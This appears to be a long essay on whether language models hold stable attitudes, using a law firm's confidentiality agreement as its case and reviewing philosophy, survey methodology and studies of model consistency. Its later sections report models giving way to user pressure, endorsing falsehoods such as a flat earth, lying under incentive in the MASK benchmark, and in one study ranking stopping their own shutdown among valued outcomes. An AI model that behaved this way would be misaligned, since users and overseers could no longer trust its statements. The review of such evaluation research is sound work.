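Jonathan Birch denies that any of these parties lasts through a conversation. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), quoted by Keeling and Street, he argues that each step is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, and that only the written record connects them. He calls the appearance of a lasting companion an illusion. As Keeling and Street put it, he thinks users project the character onto the conversation, much as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* befriends a volleyball named Wilson.

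Keeling and Street reply that Wilson gives nobody any reason to revise a prediction. Two castaways guessing at Wilson's opinions would have no reason to converge, whereas clerks guessing whether the assistant will release a file can watch what it does and correct their guesses in the same way. Such correction is good evidence that the clerks are tracking something outside their own heads. It is evidence of a mind only if Dennett's account of minds is right, which Keeling and Street assume for the sake of the argument.

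The dispute is also about what could connect one step to the next. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, traces it to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is overlapping chains of memories, intentions and traits, whatever causes them. Birch explicitly rejects using this view to defend a lasting speaker.

Beckmann and Butlin argue that he underestimates the connections. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, and later steps draw on them. Beckmann and Butlin gave the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the assistant had come to describe itself as conscious. Without changing the text, they shifted the stored results for the assistant's earlier turns towards its usual character. When they then asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered version always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and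 the altered version always called itself a "language model".

So the character depended on more than the words in the transcript. This was a small, preliminary experiment on one model. Providers also usually rebuild the stored results from the transcript when a conversation moves between servers. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the same model, given the same transcript, rebuilds nearly identical states, though Birch could still call that a series of reconstructions.

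Birch allows that a model might have momentary mental states while computing a single token. A yes might then express a judgement made at that moment. But no speaker would last long enough to carry out an intention to withhold the files at four o'clock.

### What counts as inconsistency

The firm can't settle the matter by asking the assistant. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan asks Claude to suppose he is having a similar conversation with another instance of Claude in a second window. Claude describes the two instances as parallel instantiations of the same underlying patterns, but this description fits almost any of these views. Shanahan finds such imagery useful but doesn't treat it as evidence of an inner life.

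The choice of party changes the verdict on the same behaviour:

| Who the party is | Accepts the terms in A, refuses them in B | Accepts in A, then leaks a file in A | Accepts in A, then a prompt turns it into a villain, who leaks a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | One inconsistent party | One inconsistent party | One inconsistent party |
| The character, in any conversation | One inconsistent party | One inconsistent party | Two parties |
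| The character, in one conversation | Two parties | One inconsistent party | Perhaps two parties |
| The conversation thread | Two parties | One inconsistent party | One inconsistent party |

The views are easiest to abuse in the last column. Congdon objects that if a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, they are better described as highly context-dependent predictions than as a psychological state. Keeling and Street suggest that such a sudden change may replace one character with another, whereas gradual drift is compatible with a single character changing as people do. Their suggestion is reasonable, but a developer could use it to excuse any leak by attributing it to a new character.

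The claim that a different character leaked the file needs evidence besides the leak. For Beckmann and Butlin, a persona is a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that we can recognise when it recurs. If the speaker who leaks the file also starts recommending fraud and insulting the clerk, we have some reason to think a different character has taken over. If it is otherwise as polite and careful as before, the simpler explanation is that the assistant that agreed has broken its agreement.

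### Agreements that outlast the conversation

If the conversation is the party, a stable attitude is easier to achieve, because answers in other conversations no longer count against it. But the conversation can't keep a long agreement. The firm may owe a client secrecy for ten years, but the conversation may end this afternoon when the clerk closes the window.

The firm could reopen conversation A each morning with its full history, which on Chalmers's definition would continue the same thread. Or it could paste a note into every new conversation saying that the assistant has agreed to the terms. On the narrow view, the note would report another assistant's agreement, and the firm would have to ask each new assistant to accept the terms, as it would ask each new temporary worker. Over ten years, the firm would rely on the model's tendency to produce assistants that accept the terms and keep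 them. The refusal in B would be evidence about that tendency, even if no assistant had been inconsistent.

Even within one conversation, it can be doubtful whether the party that assented still exists. Ricaud and Galushko found rules about consent to modification in 35 of their 40 draft constitutions. Some required an agent's consent before anyone returned it to an earlier state, split it into several agents or rewrote its values. Ricaud and Galushko point out that human law on consent presupposes that whoever consents survives what they consent to. None of the 627 clauses addressed whether consent given before such a change would bind whoever existed afterwards.

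The firm's agreement has the same gap. If the assistant refuses the terms, a clerk can delete the refusal and ask again. Suppose the model says yes only one time in five. The chance of getting at least one yes in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

The conversation that the clerk keeps would contain a single, unhesitating yes. If the party is that conversation, it agreed the first time anyone asked, but if the party is the model, it probably refused several times first, in answers the clerk threw away. Rolling back to a point before the yes can also remove an agreement, since the thread that continues from there has no record of it.

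Copying raises a different problem. If the firm duplicates the conversation just after the yes, both copies have the agreement in their history, and it seems fair to hold both to it. But if one then leaks a file and the other doesn't, it is unclear whether the party that agreed has kept its word. This doesn't undermine the earlier proposal to test sincerity by continuing a saved conversation in many different ways, because that test concerns how the party was disposed when it said yes, before the copies diverged.

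Rewriting is the most common case, since developers regularly replace their models. If the provider installs a new model and the clerk then resumes conversation A, Chalmers would say that the party who agreed is still there, while Beckmann and Butlin would say that a new party has inherited the transcript. The firm can protect its client without deciding who is right, by asking the new model to accept the terms and testing it again before giving it access to the files.

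## How can a held attitude be told from an answer made up on the spot?

Even when the firm knows whose yes it is relying on, it can't tell from the yes alone whether the model already held an attitude or produced an answer only because the question called for one. Survey researchers have long had the same worry about people. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, go back to a 1948 study of voters in Elmira and estimate that between 11% and 33% of them reported a different vote choice when interviewed again a month later. The range is wide because some voters dropped out between the interviews.

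### Coin tossers and bad questions

The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed a panel survey that had put the same questions to the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side two years later, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate, Smith (1981) explains why Converse didn't think these people had changed their minds. Overall opinion hardly moved, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel out changes in the other almost exactly. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart, although people had twice as long to change their minds.

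Converse suggested instead that some people held a fixed opinion, while the rest had none and chose at random, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call the second group's answers "non-attitudes". If he was right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was choosing at random, so their 1958 answers should not have helped predict their 1960 answers. Those who gave the same answer both times were a mixture of people with opinions and people who had happened to guess the same way twice, so their answers should have helped somewhat. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, Converse expected correlations of 0 for the switchers and 0.47 for the repeaters, and found 0.004 and 0.49. (A correlation of 1 means that one answer predicts the other perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't help.) The model fitted other questions less well, and he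 allowed for a small third group who really had changed their minds.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the panel and attributed the inconsistent answers to vague questions. Someone who wants the government to build houses but not power stations has no accurate answer to a question that covers both, and might agree one year and disagree the next without any change of view. Achen estimated that such vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. Converse thought the wording was sound, since the same team had written reliable questions on other subjects. But Achen points out that Converse had to revise the questions for politicians, who found them too simple to answer.

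Each side could win this argument by definition. Researchers who assume that everyone has a fixed attitude will blame any wavering on the question, while those who assume that attitudes never waver will conclude from any wavering that there is no attitude. Smith criticizes the first line of reasoning, and also doubts that the public divides neatly into people with attitudes and people without them. One person may have no idea what a question is about, another may understand it and not care, and a third may form a real opinion on hearing it. He sees a continuum between attitudes and non-attitudes, much as Schwitzgebel does between believing and not believing.

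### What three interviews can separate

If the same people's answers to the same question in two interviews correlate at only 0.6, their attitudes may have changed, or the question may measure them badly. A third interview can distinguish these explanations, given some assumptions. The sociologist David Heise published the method in 1969, and the *heise* function in the statistics program R applies it.

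Call the correlations between the answers r₁₂, r₂₃ and r₁₃, where r₁₃ links the first interview with the third. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in attitude. Stability is the correlation between people's underlying attitudes at two interviews. Suppose that reliability R is the same each time, that errors in one interview are unrelated to errors in another, and that people's attitudes at each interview depend on the past only through their attitudes at the one before. Then

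r₁₂ = R·s₁₂, r₂₃ = R·s₂₃ and r₁₃ = R·s₁₂·s₂₃,

where s₁₂ and s₂₃ are the stabilities over the two gaps. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves R alone:

reliability = r₁₂·r₂₃ / r₁₃

stability from first to third interview = r₁₃ / R = r₁₃² / (r₁₂·r₂₃)

With r₁₂ = r₂₃ = 0.6 and r₁₃ = 0.45, reliability is 0.36 ÷ 0.45 = 0.8, and stability is 0.2025 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.56. So the question measures the attitude fairly reliably, and people's attitudes changed. The method also suits cases where researchers expect change. In *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, Valera applies it to a test that 74 adults took once before and twice after training in a family planning method.

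The estimates are fragile. If r₁₃ had been 0.40 instead of 0.45, reliability would have been 0.9 and stability only 0.44. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* reports that sampling error can be very large, especially when stability is low, and that even minor departures from the assumed process of change can badly bias the estimates.

When all three correlations are 0.4, they fit two different accounts equally well. In Achen's, everyone kept the same attitude and the question measured it badly. The formulas give this result, with a reliability of 0.16 ÷ 0.4 = 0.4 and a stability of 1. In Converse's, some people hold a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. Suppose a population is evenly divided on a yes/no question, and 40% hold a fixed opinion while 60% toss a coin at every interview. The opinion holders always repeat themselves and the coin tossers' answers are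 unrelated, so each correlation is again 0.4.

Converse's test wouldn't help here either. If everyone had a fixed opinion and reported it correctly about 82% of the time, the three correlations would be 0.4. The switchers' later answers would correlate at 0 and the repeaters' at 0.57, exactly as in the population with 60% coin tossers. More interviews would separate the two populations. After ten, about 40% of the population with coin tossers would have given the same answer every time, compared with about 13% of the population in which everyone had a fixed opinion. Interviewing voters ten times about electric power is impractical, but a tester can easily ask a language model the same question ten or even a thousand times.

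### Answering from whatever comes to mind

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) reject Converse and Achen's shared assumption that anyone with an attitude has a single fixed one. They describe a teacher who insisted in May that the government should spend more, because schools were in crisis. A month later the teacher wanted cuts, because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher seems to have cared about both schools and the size of government, and thought of a different one each time.

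On their account, most people carry around conflicting "considerations", meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue or the other. When someone asks a question, a few considerations come to mind, partly by chance and partly because something has recently brought them up. People answer by averaging whatever has come to mind. If 80% of a person's considerations favour more spending and she answers from one drawn at random, she will favour it 80% of the time. Her answers in two interviews will differ with probability

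2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

Such a person leans firmly one way, so her response isn't random, but she doesn't have a settled answer that a better question would reveal.

To test the theory, interviewers in 1987 asked people to talk through their answers, once in May and again in June. When people had to say what a question brought to mind before answering it, about three-quarters showed some conflict. People whose remarks were more consistent also gave more stable answers. Among those who explained their answers about government aid to black Americans after giving them, 96% of the people whose remarks all pointed the same way took the same side both times, compared with 57% of those whose remarks were evenly split. The evenly split group had only seven people, but the pattern was similar on other issues. Conflict within a single interview predicted almost nothing, because most conflict appeared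 only when the two interviews were compared. The teacher sounded quite certain both times, so a tester shouldn't expect speakers to report their own conflicting views.

The theory also explains why earlier questions affect later ones. In a Cold War survey, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States, but the figure was 73% among those who had first been asked about American reporters in Russia. The first question reminded people of fairness, which is a relevant reason, so its influence wasn't obviously a mistake. But a person who had already weighed fairness wouldn't have needed the reminder.

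Jenke and King doubt that any of these explanations accounts for most of the wavering. In 53 online surveys, they asked people the same two-option question twice, a few questions apart, and on average 23% changed their answer. Improving the wording of four questions didn't significantly change how often people switched. Neither did putting the same lead-in question before both askings, which should have steadied the answers if shifting considerations were the main cause. Jenke and King then told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and asked them to vote in four such contests. The sensible policy is to choose A every time, but 45% didn't do so. Across eight experiments of this kind, about half chose partly at random.

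They conclude that some randomness is intrinsic to people. Their respondents had little at stake and were mostly choosing between imaginary candidates, so the finding may not apply to promises. But it makes a changed answer weaker evidence that someone lacks a belief, since these people's answers varied even though they had just been told what to believe.

Jenke and King also say that lasting dispositions and judgements formed when needed look the same to an observer. That seems right for repeated answers to one question. A dispositionalist would add that someone who reliably reaches the same judgement whenever the question arises already has much of what it takes to believe it. Language models compute every answer afresh, so if that were enough to make an answer improvised, a model could never express a held attitude. A more useful test is whether the answer depends on what the question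 is about or on incidental details of how and when someone asks it.

### Ten ways to ask for secrecy

Repeated questions are easier to use as a test with a model than with people. Jenke and King explain that repeating a question is a fair test only if nothing relevant has changed and the person doesn't remember the first asking. Waiting longer makes people more likely to forget, but it also gives more time for things to change. Fresh conversations with the same model meet both conditions. Since the weights are fixed, the tester doesn't have to separate changes of attitude over time from error and can concentrate on the question's wording.

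The firm could write ten requests that all seem to ask for the same thing, such as "Please keep these files confidential" and "Don't share what's in these files", and put each to the model many times. If the model says yes 70% of the time on average, it could be saying yes to every wording 70% of the time, or always saying yes to seven wordings and never to the other three.

The patterns differ in how much of the variation the wording explains. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance of all the answers is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in both. The part due to wording is the average squared distance between each wording's rate of yes and the overall rate. In the first pattern every distance is zero, so wording explains none of the variance. In the second it is

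(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21,

which is all of it. Repeating a single wording would show the difference too. Two answers to the same wording would differ 42% of the time in the first pattern and never in the second. Real models can fall in between, as the earlier comparison of repeated and reworded TruthfulQA questions suggests.

A model that fits the first pattern treats the ten wordings alike, so it may be responding to what they have in common. To check, the firm could ask it to publish the files. If it also agrees to that 70% of the time, its agreement doesn't depend on the terms. If it nearly always refuses, it leans towards secrecy, much as Zaller and Feldman's respondents lean towards one side, but has no settled answer to the original request.

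A tester could easily miss this pattern by setting the temperature to zero, which turns a 70% chance of yes into a yes every time. After ten identical answers, the tester might conclude that the model was committed. Sampling many answers at a nonzero temperature, or reading the probabilities directly, avoids this mistake.

In the second pattern, the model answers each wording the same way every time, but it refuses three of the requests. Perhaps those three ask for secrecy "whatever happens", and the model won't promise to defy a court. Then it may have a more exact attitude than the tester allowed for, and the fault lies with the tester's questions, as Achen would expect. But if the three differ from the rest only in saying "disclose" instead of "share", the model has a fixed reaction to a word and not an attitude to the terms. The firm can find out which explanation is right by writing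 new requests, predicting which ones the model will refuse, and checking the predictions.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Answers can also be consistent with each other without reflecting an attitude the speaker already held. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments in which people put a value on familiar products and simple experiences. Their first valuations depended heavily on an arbitrary number, sometimes taken from their social security number. But their later valuations were sensible relative to the first, and they offered more for better quality or a larger amount of something good.

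Consistent answers can be misleading. Suppose one shopper starts from a high number and offers $40 for an ordinary bottle of wine and $60 for a fine one, while another starts from a low number and offers $10 and $15. Both rank the bottles correctly and offer 50% more for the fine one, so either would seem to have definite tastes. We could see that the amounts were arbitrary only by comparing the two shoppers or by giving one of them a different starting number. Ariely and colleagues call this result an "illusion of order". They found that experience with a product didn't reduce the starting number's effect, and that the effect wasn't limited to cash prices.

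The shoppers may still hold the view that the fine bottle is better. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely and colleagues report three further studies suggesting that, in some cases, people who had sampled an experience had no prior sense even of whether it was good or bad.

The firm could run into the same problem if it asked the model how large a loss to a client would justify releasing a file. The model might name a small sum for a press cutting, a larger one for a contract and a very large one for bank details. That order might reflect a real view about which files are more sensitive. But if all three sums rose tenfold whenever the tester first mentioned a big number, the model would have no settled view about how large a loss justifies releasing a file.

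MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes a theory that a first decision "imprints" preferences that were easy to influence until then. On this theory, an improvised answer can be the start of a held attitude. If the model improvises a yes and then keeps to it through everything that follows, the firm may not care that the attitude began with the question. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes most researchers as taking a middle position between preferences that already exist and preferences that people construct for the occasion. Within one conversation, later answers may agree with the first simply because the model can still read it in the context. Agreement between separate conversations is better evidence that the model held the attitude before the first question.

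### What a held attitude predicts

A tester who wants to separate the two possibilities can look for places where they lead to different results:

| What the tester does | If the model holds the attitude | If it improvises |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the request without changing the terms | The answer stays the same | Small changes of wording often change the answer |
| First brings up a topic with no bearing on the terms | The answer stays the same | The answer shifts with the topic |
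| Mentions an arbitrary number, then asks for an amount | The amount stays about the same | The amount follows the number, even if the ranking holds |
| Changes which question comes first | Later answers stay the same | Later answers fit whichever answer came first |
| Offers "I have no settled view" as a reply | The model rarely takes it | The model often takes it |
| Gives a good reason to change | The answer changes, and related answers change to match | The reason has no more effect than an irrelevant remark |

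These are tendencies, and no single result is decisive. People do seem more prone to order effects when they are ambivalent. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments in which earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue they thought important, and didn't shift other people's answers.

Offering a "don't know" option also changes how people answer. In a 1978 survey that Smith describes, 4.7% of people said they didn't know how liberal or conservative they were when the question didn't mention that option, compared with 22.4% when it did. Without the option, many of the additional people would presumably have picked a position only because the question seemed to require one. A "don't know" from a model is harder to interpret, because developers may have trained it to disclaim opinions whether or not its other behaviour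 is consistent.

Asking for more thought is a less useful test than it sounds. Zaller and Feldman expected people to give more stable answers after talking through an issue, because more of their considerations would come to mind. The answers were no more stable, and those of less politically aware people seemed to become less so, though a difference in how the two groups could decline to answer may explain that. Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which giving reasons made people's stated attitudes a worse guide, perhaps because reasons crowd out feelings. So if a model changes its answer after writing out its reasoning, the firm shouldn't assume that the model really holds the second answer.

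The last row of the table matters most, because a program that printed "yes" to every request would pass the tests of rewording, irrelevant topics and question order. If the client publishes the Harlow file, a model that intended to protect the client's secrets should stop withholding that file, stop treating summaries of it as sensitive, and keep protecting the client's other secrets. If a clerk only says that the client is thinking of publishing the file, the model should behave as before.

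## Do models keep their positions across wording, context and pressure?

Researchers have run versions of many of these tests on real models by rewording a question, moving it into a different task, putting a long conversation before it, or telling the model its answer is wrong. Rewording often has the smallest effect. Models change their choices more when the surrounding task changes, and some abandon a correct answer because a user asserts a wrong one.

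Such results can have more than one explanation. A model may give a steady answer because its developers trained it to repeat a formula, and it may change its answer because it has been given a good argument or faces a different situation. An experiment is evidence about attitudes only if its controls can distinguish between these possibilities.

### The same choice in a different task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. In one experiment, the model had to say which of two countries had better vibes, cooler people, more beautiful people or a more interesting culture, or which was more democratic or had the higher life expectancy. The question came up either on its own or while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script.

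Trhlik and colleagues compared these five settings two at a time, for each model and each question, for a total of 300 comparisons. In 37% of them, the model's choices differed by more than chance would readily explain. The figure was also 37% for Llama 3.3 70B alone, and they tried other changes on that model. Paraphrasing the question produced a detectable difference in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%). Changing the temperature did so in 5%, about what chance alone would produce. These percentages measure how often a difference was detectable, not how big it was, and three cases are few. Still, the law firm could try ten wordings of its request for secrecy, find that the model accepts them all, and learn little about what the model does while drafting a letter.

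The models may not have done anything wrong. A speechwriter who praises Peru for one client and Japan for another hasn't changed her mind, and a vlog script has to sound like the person who will read it aloud. Trhlik and colleagues say they didn't separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in its prediction of what the user expects.

Life expectancy is the same in a vlog as in a school essay, so a model's answers about it should not change with the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices about life expectancy differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of settings, while those of the Chinese model Qwen3 differed in none. With thousands of choices in each comparison, even a small difference can be significant. On the two factual questions, the average gap between richer and poorer countries in a model's ranking moved by only 0.4 places from one setting to another, compared with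 1.9 places on matters of taste. The setting therefore sometimes affected factual answers, but it had a larger effect on questions with no correct answer.

A second experiment used 50 outcomes, such as averting a death in a given region, receiving a sum of money, or stopping the AI's own shutdown. Models ranked the outcomes in much the same order across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But the rate at which a model traded money against a human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a vlog, and for none in the other three settings. A school assignment is not a reason to value a life less, but the model may only have been writing the kind of argument expected in such an essay.

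The bare question was also one of the more unusual settings, not an average of the others. Asking a model about its values with no task attached therefore tests it in one more situation, possibly one that seldom arises at work.

### After ten rounds of debate

Conversation can move a model further than a change of task. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5's stated beliefs by having it choose between a statement supporting a position and one opposing it, before and after ten rounds of debate with another model. Its choice changed in 54.7% of cases. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, it moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original side.

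The questions were also contentious. Thirty were moral dilemmas, and the other thirty were requests that one model would grant and another would refuse. On the same test, Claude 4 Sonnet switched in 24.9% of cases and DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4%. GPT-5's rate rose to 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information.

Grok 4 took sides on 51 political survey questions, on subjects such as gun control and abortion, then read long texts from the opposing side and answered the questions again. It switched sides 27.2% of the time without anyone arguing with it.

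Some of this could be the kind of random wavering that Jenke and King found in people. The best control would be to ask each model twice, with an equally long text on an unrelated subject in between. A web research task is a rough substitute. After one, GPT-5 changed its position on only 1.7% of the political questions, so randomness probably explains little of its movement on those. Its positions on the moral dilemmas may be less settled to begin with.

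It is harder to tell how much of the movement was justified. Geng and colleagues suggest that Claude's refusals often persuaded its opponent that a request was harmful. If GPT-5 switched because Claude had pointed out a danger it had missed, it responded well to a reason. The 54.7% doesn't distinguish such cases from ones in which GPT-5 merely gave in. A tester could separate them by running each debate twice, with the opponent arguing a different side each time. A model that always ends up agreeing with its opponent is following the speaker and not the arguments, which would move it only towards the better-supported side.

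As a different control, Geng and colleagues blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each survey topic in some of the reading material. Grok 4 shifted about as often after reading these versions of the conservative texts as it had with the sentences left in. They conclude that the general framing of a text moves models more than its information on the topic. But when Grok 4 read only the ten most relevant sentences from those texts, it still shifted in 76.7% of cases, compared with 90% for the full versions. (Both rates are far above 27.2% because this was a small selection of texts and topics.) Grok 4 therefore shifted in most cases whether it read only a few relevant sentences or a long text without them. Removing 200 sentences from a book also leaves most of its argument in place.

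The models' actions changed as well as their statements. When each choice of action implied a position, GPT-5's actions shifted in 40.6% of cases after debate and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 40.0%, although Claude's statements had shifted in only 24.9%. In longer persuasion, statements changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing. A clerk who asks "Do you still agree to the terms?" could therefore keep getting a yes from a model that has become more likely to disclose the files.

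### Basic facts under attack

A good argument can give a model reason to change its position on a moral dilemma, so some researchers test claims that a model has no good reason to give up. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, showed that the ChatGPT of that time often dropped correct solutions when users made absurd objections. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to make sixteen models give up simpler claims: that the earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Apollo landings happened, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Barcelona is not the capital of Spain.

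Their scripts target the model and its relationship with the user, not the facts. One argument is that the model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing. Another is that friends trust each other, so the model should trust the user. Other scripts use the model's earlier concessions against it or criticise how it argues. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement.

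All eight models available in October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns. In a supplement, Sokol and colleagues report more varied results for their successors of February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 held out on all five claims. GPT-5.2 reasoned from a flat earth as a hypothesis but would not affirm it, and Sonnet 4.5 eventually ended the conversation. The smaller GPT-5-mini gave way on all five. DeepSeek Reasoner deferred to the user over its training and affirmed that the earth is flat. Gemini 3 Pro said that evolution is false, then retracted the claim when the user demanded that it repeat it without caveats.

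In the later version of the paper, even the three models that had held out gave way under further attacks. But Sokol and colleagues ran each script five times and counted a single lapse as giving way, so their results show that every model can fail, not how often it does. They also counted suspending judgement as giving way, though it is a much smaller retreat than asserting a falsehood. And they didn't try the scripts on people, some of whom might also give way after twenty rounds of scepticism.

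The results are good evidence that the models were treating basic facts as matters for debate. The models held their position while they could offer a rebuttal and gave it up when they no longer could. A person who can't answer a sceptic usually still believes that the earth is round and assumes that something is wrong with the argument.

In another test, Sokol and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality and then attacked its position on the Moon landings. By the end, it said it had no justified level of confidence that Apollo happened and would say 50% if forced to give a number. The researchers infer that its earlier steadiness was a rhetorical tool that a change of personality could remove. But this attack involved long philosophical argument and personal criticism, and the ordinary GPT-5.2 also gave way to arguments of that kind. To show that the friendly personality was responsible,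 they would have to run the same script with and without it.

Sokol and colleagues expect core commitments to be better protected than those acquired during a conversation, so it should be easier to get a model to abandon a promise of secrecy made an hour ago than to deny that 2 + 2 = 4. But the scripts worked partly because the models tended to stay consistent with what they had already conceded, and the confidentiality agreement would be one of those concessions. This tendency might help protect the files until someone got the model to agree that partners keep nothing from each other.

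### When the user simply says otherwise

Most users who disagree with a model just tell it that it is wrong, rather than arguing like sceptical philosophers. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested how five models respond to this kind of pressure, using questions about images such as clock faces, pathology slides and mathematical figures. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* that tests with correct answers can confuse inconsistency with inability to solve the task, and keeping only these questions partly addresses that problem.

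The user then asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways: as a plain statement, as a belief, with great conviction, by claiming authority, or by saying that others agreed. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched to the user's wrong answer, averaged over the five ways.

| Model | User's claim comes with the question | User's claim comes after the model has answered |
|---|---|---|
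| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0 | 23.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9 | 10.8 |

Plainly stating the user's answer was usually the most effective kind of pressure. When the statement came with the question, GPT-5.4-Mini adopted the user's answer 78.9% of the time, compared with 17.9% when the user stressed their certainty. To check that this didn't depend on exact wording, Islam and colleagues wrote three more versions of each kind of pressure. Results varied about twice as much between kinds as between versions of the same kind.

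Perhaps these models treated a plain statement as information supplied with the question, and a show of certainty as an attempt to win the argument. If so, they were too trusting rather than too eager to please. A casual "the Harlow file isn't confidential" may then be more dangerous to the firm than an angry demand from someone claiming to be the senior partner.

Grok 4.2 was much steadier once it had given an answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less so. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran (2025) measured models' confidence without leaving their first answer in the context, to separate confidence from the influence of an answer the model can still read. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview all favoured an answer because they had chosen it. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them compared with advice that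 agreed. These two tendencies can make the same model seem stubborn in one conversation and too easily swayed in another.

A model should defend its answers more firmly when it is confident in them. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes the modest standard that, on average, a belief-consistent model gives way no more often when it is confident than when it is unsure. Suppose one model gives way on 60% of the answers it is unsure of and 20% of those it is confident in, while another gives way on 5% and 15%. The second gives way less often, but only the first meets the standard.

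Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, applied this idea to seven models. They told each model that its answer was incorrect, without saying why, and compared how often it stuck to its answers with how confident it had been in them. On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means the model always stuck more often to the answers it was surer of, most models had moderately positive scores. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored highest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash scored no higher than much smaller open-weight models, so general ability doesn't seem to guarantee this kind of consistency.

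A model could meet the standard and still be wrong. According to *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), confidence barely predicts correctness in models that reason at length before answering, with a correlation of 0.07. Such a model could consistently defend its confident mistakes. The firm would want a slightly different model, one that is harder to talk out of protecting a file when the label is clear than when it is ambiguous.

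### Changing the statement but not the belief

A model may also say something different under pressure while its view stays the same, as an employee might praise a product she wouldn't buy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 1,500 examples. Each pairs a prompt that gives the model an incentive to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement, with neutral questions about the same fact.

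They asked the main neutral question three times and, for yes/no facts, added two indirect questions. If the answers agreed, they treated the shared answer as the model's belief. If not, they recorded no belief and didn't count a false statement as a lie. They also excluded prompts with phrases like "new evidence suggests", because these might change the belief itself. This exclusion avoids much of the uncertainty found in the debate results, because the remaining prompts pressure the model to lie without giving it a reason to change its belief.

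Ren and colleagues tested ten widely used models of early 2025 and found that the models contradicted their own neutral answers in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often but were not more honest under pressure. When the researchers then took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its reply matched their own judgment of whether it had in 83.6% of cases.

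Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates are out of date, but the method is still useful. To apply it to the flat-earth scripts, researchers would return to a neutral question after each script and check whether the model still says the earth is flat. Sokol and colleagues told their models not to treat the claim as a mere hypothesis and didn't count openly hypothetical replies. They accept that a model could still have been playing along without saying so.

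Ren and colleagues define a model's belief by a handful of consistent answers, but a memorised formula would produce those too. They also built the intention to mislead into the scenarios instead of checking for it in each reply. A model that writes a false press statement because its instructions call for one may be following them without itself aiming to deceive.

### Steadiness that comes from training

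Developers can train some models to keep their positions under pressure. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that further training on persuasive attacks brought GPT-4o-mini to 98.6% robustness and raised Mistral 7B from 35.7% to 79.3%, while Llama models stayed below 14%. According to Sokol and colleagues, Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 4.7 on artificial data meant to make it less likely to give in when users push back. A high robustness score may therefore reflect training on the kind of pressure the test applies.

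That doesn't make the steadiness fake. Sokol and colleagues point out that a commitment developers add late in training could play as central a role as one the model picked up earlier. Nurses learn by drill to check a patient's name before giving a drug, and we still think they mean to do it. Narrow steadiness would count against an attitude. If the model resists the phrases it practised on but gives in to new ones, or protects the sentence "the file is confidential" but nothing that follows from it, it has learned a formula.

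Testers can look for this by asking about related matters. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, show that a model that states a fact the same way every time can still change its answer under mild interference from the context. They propose checking whether the model is also right about related facts. For the firm's agreement, testers could ask the model to summarise a labelled file, translate it, confirm a guess about its contents or use it as a template for another client's letter.

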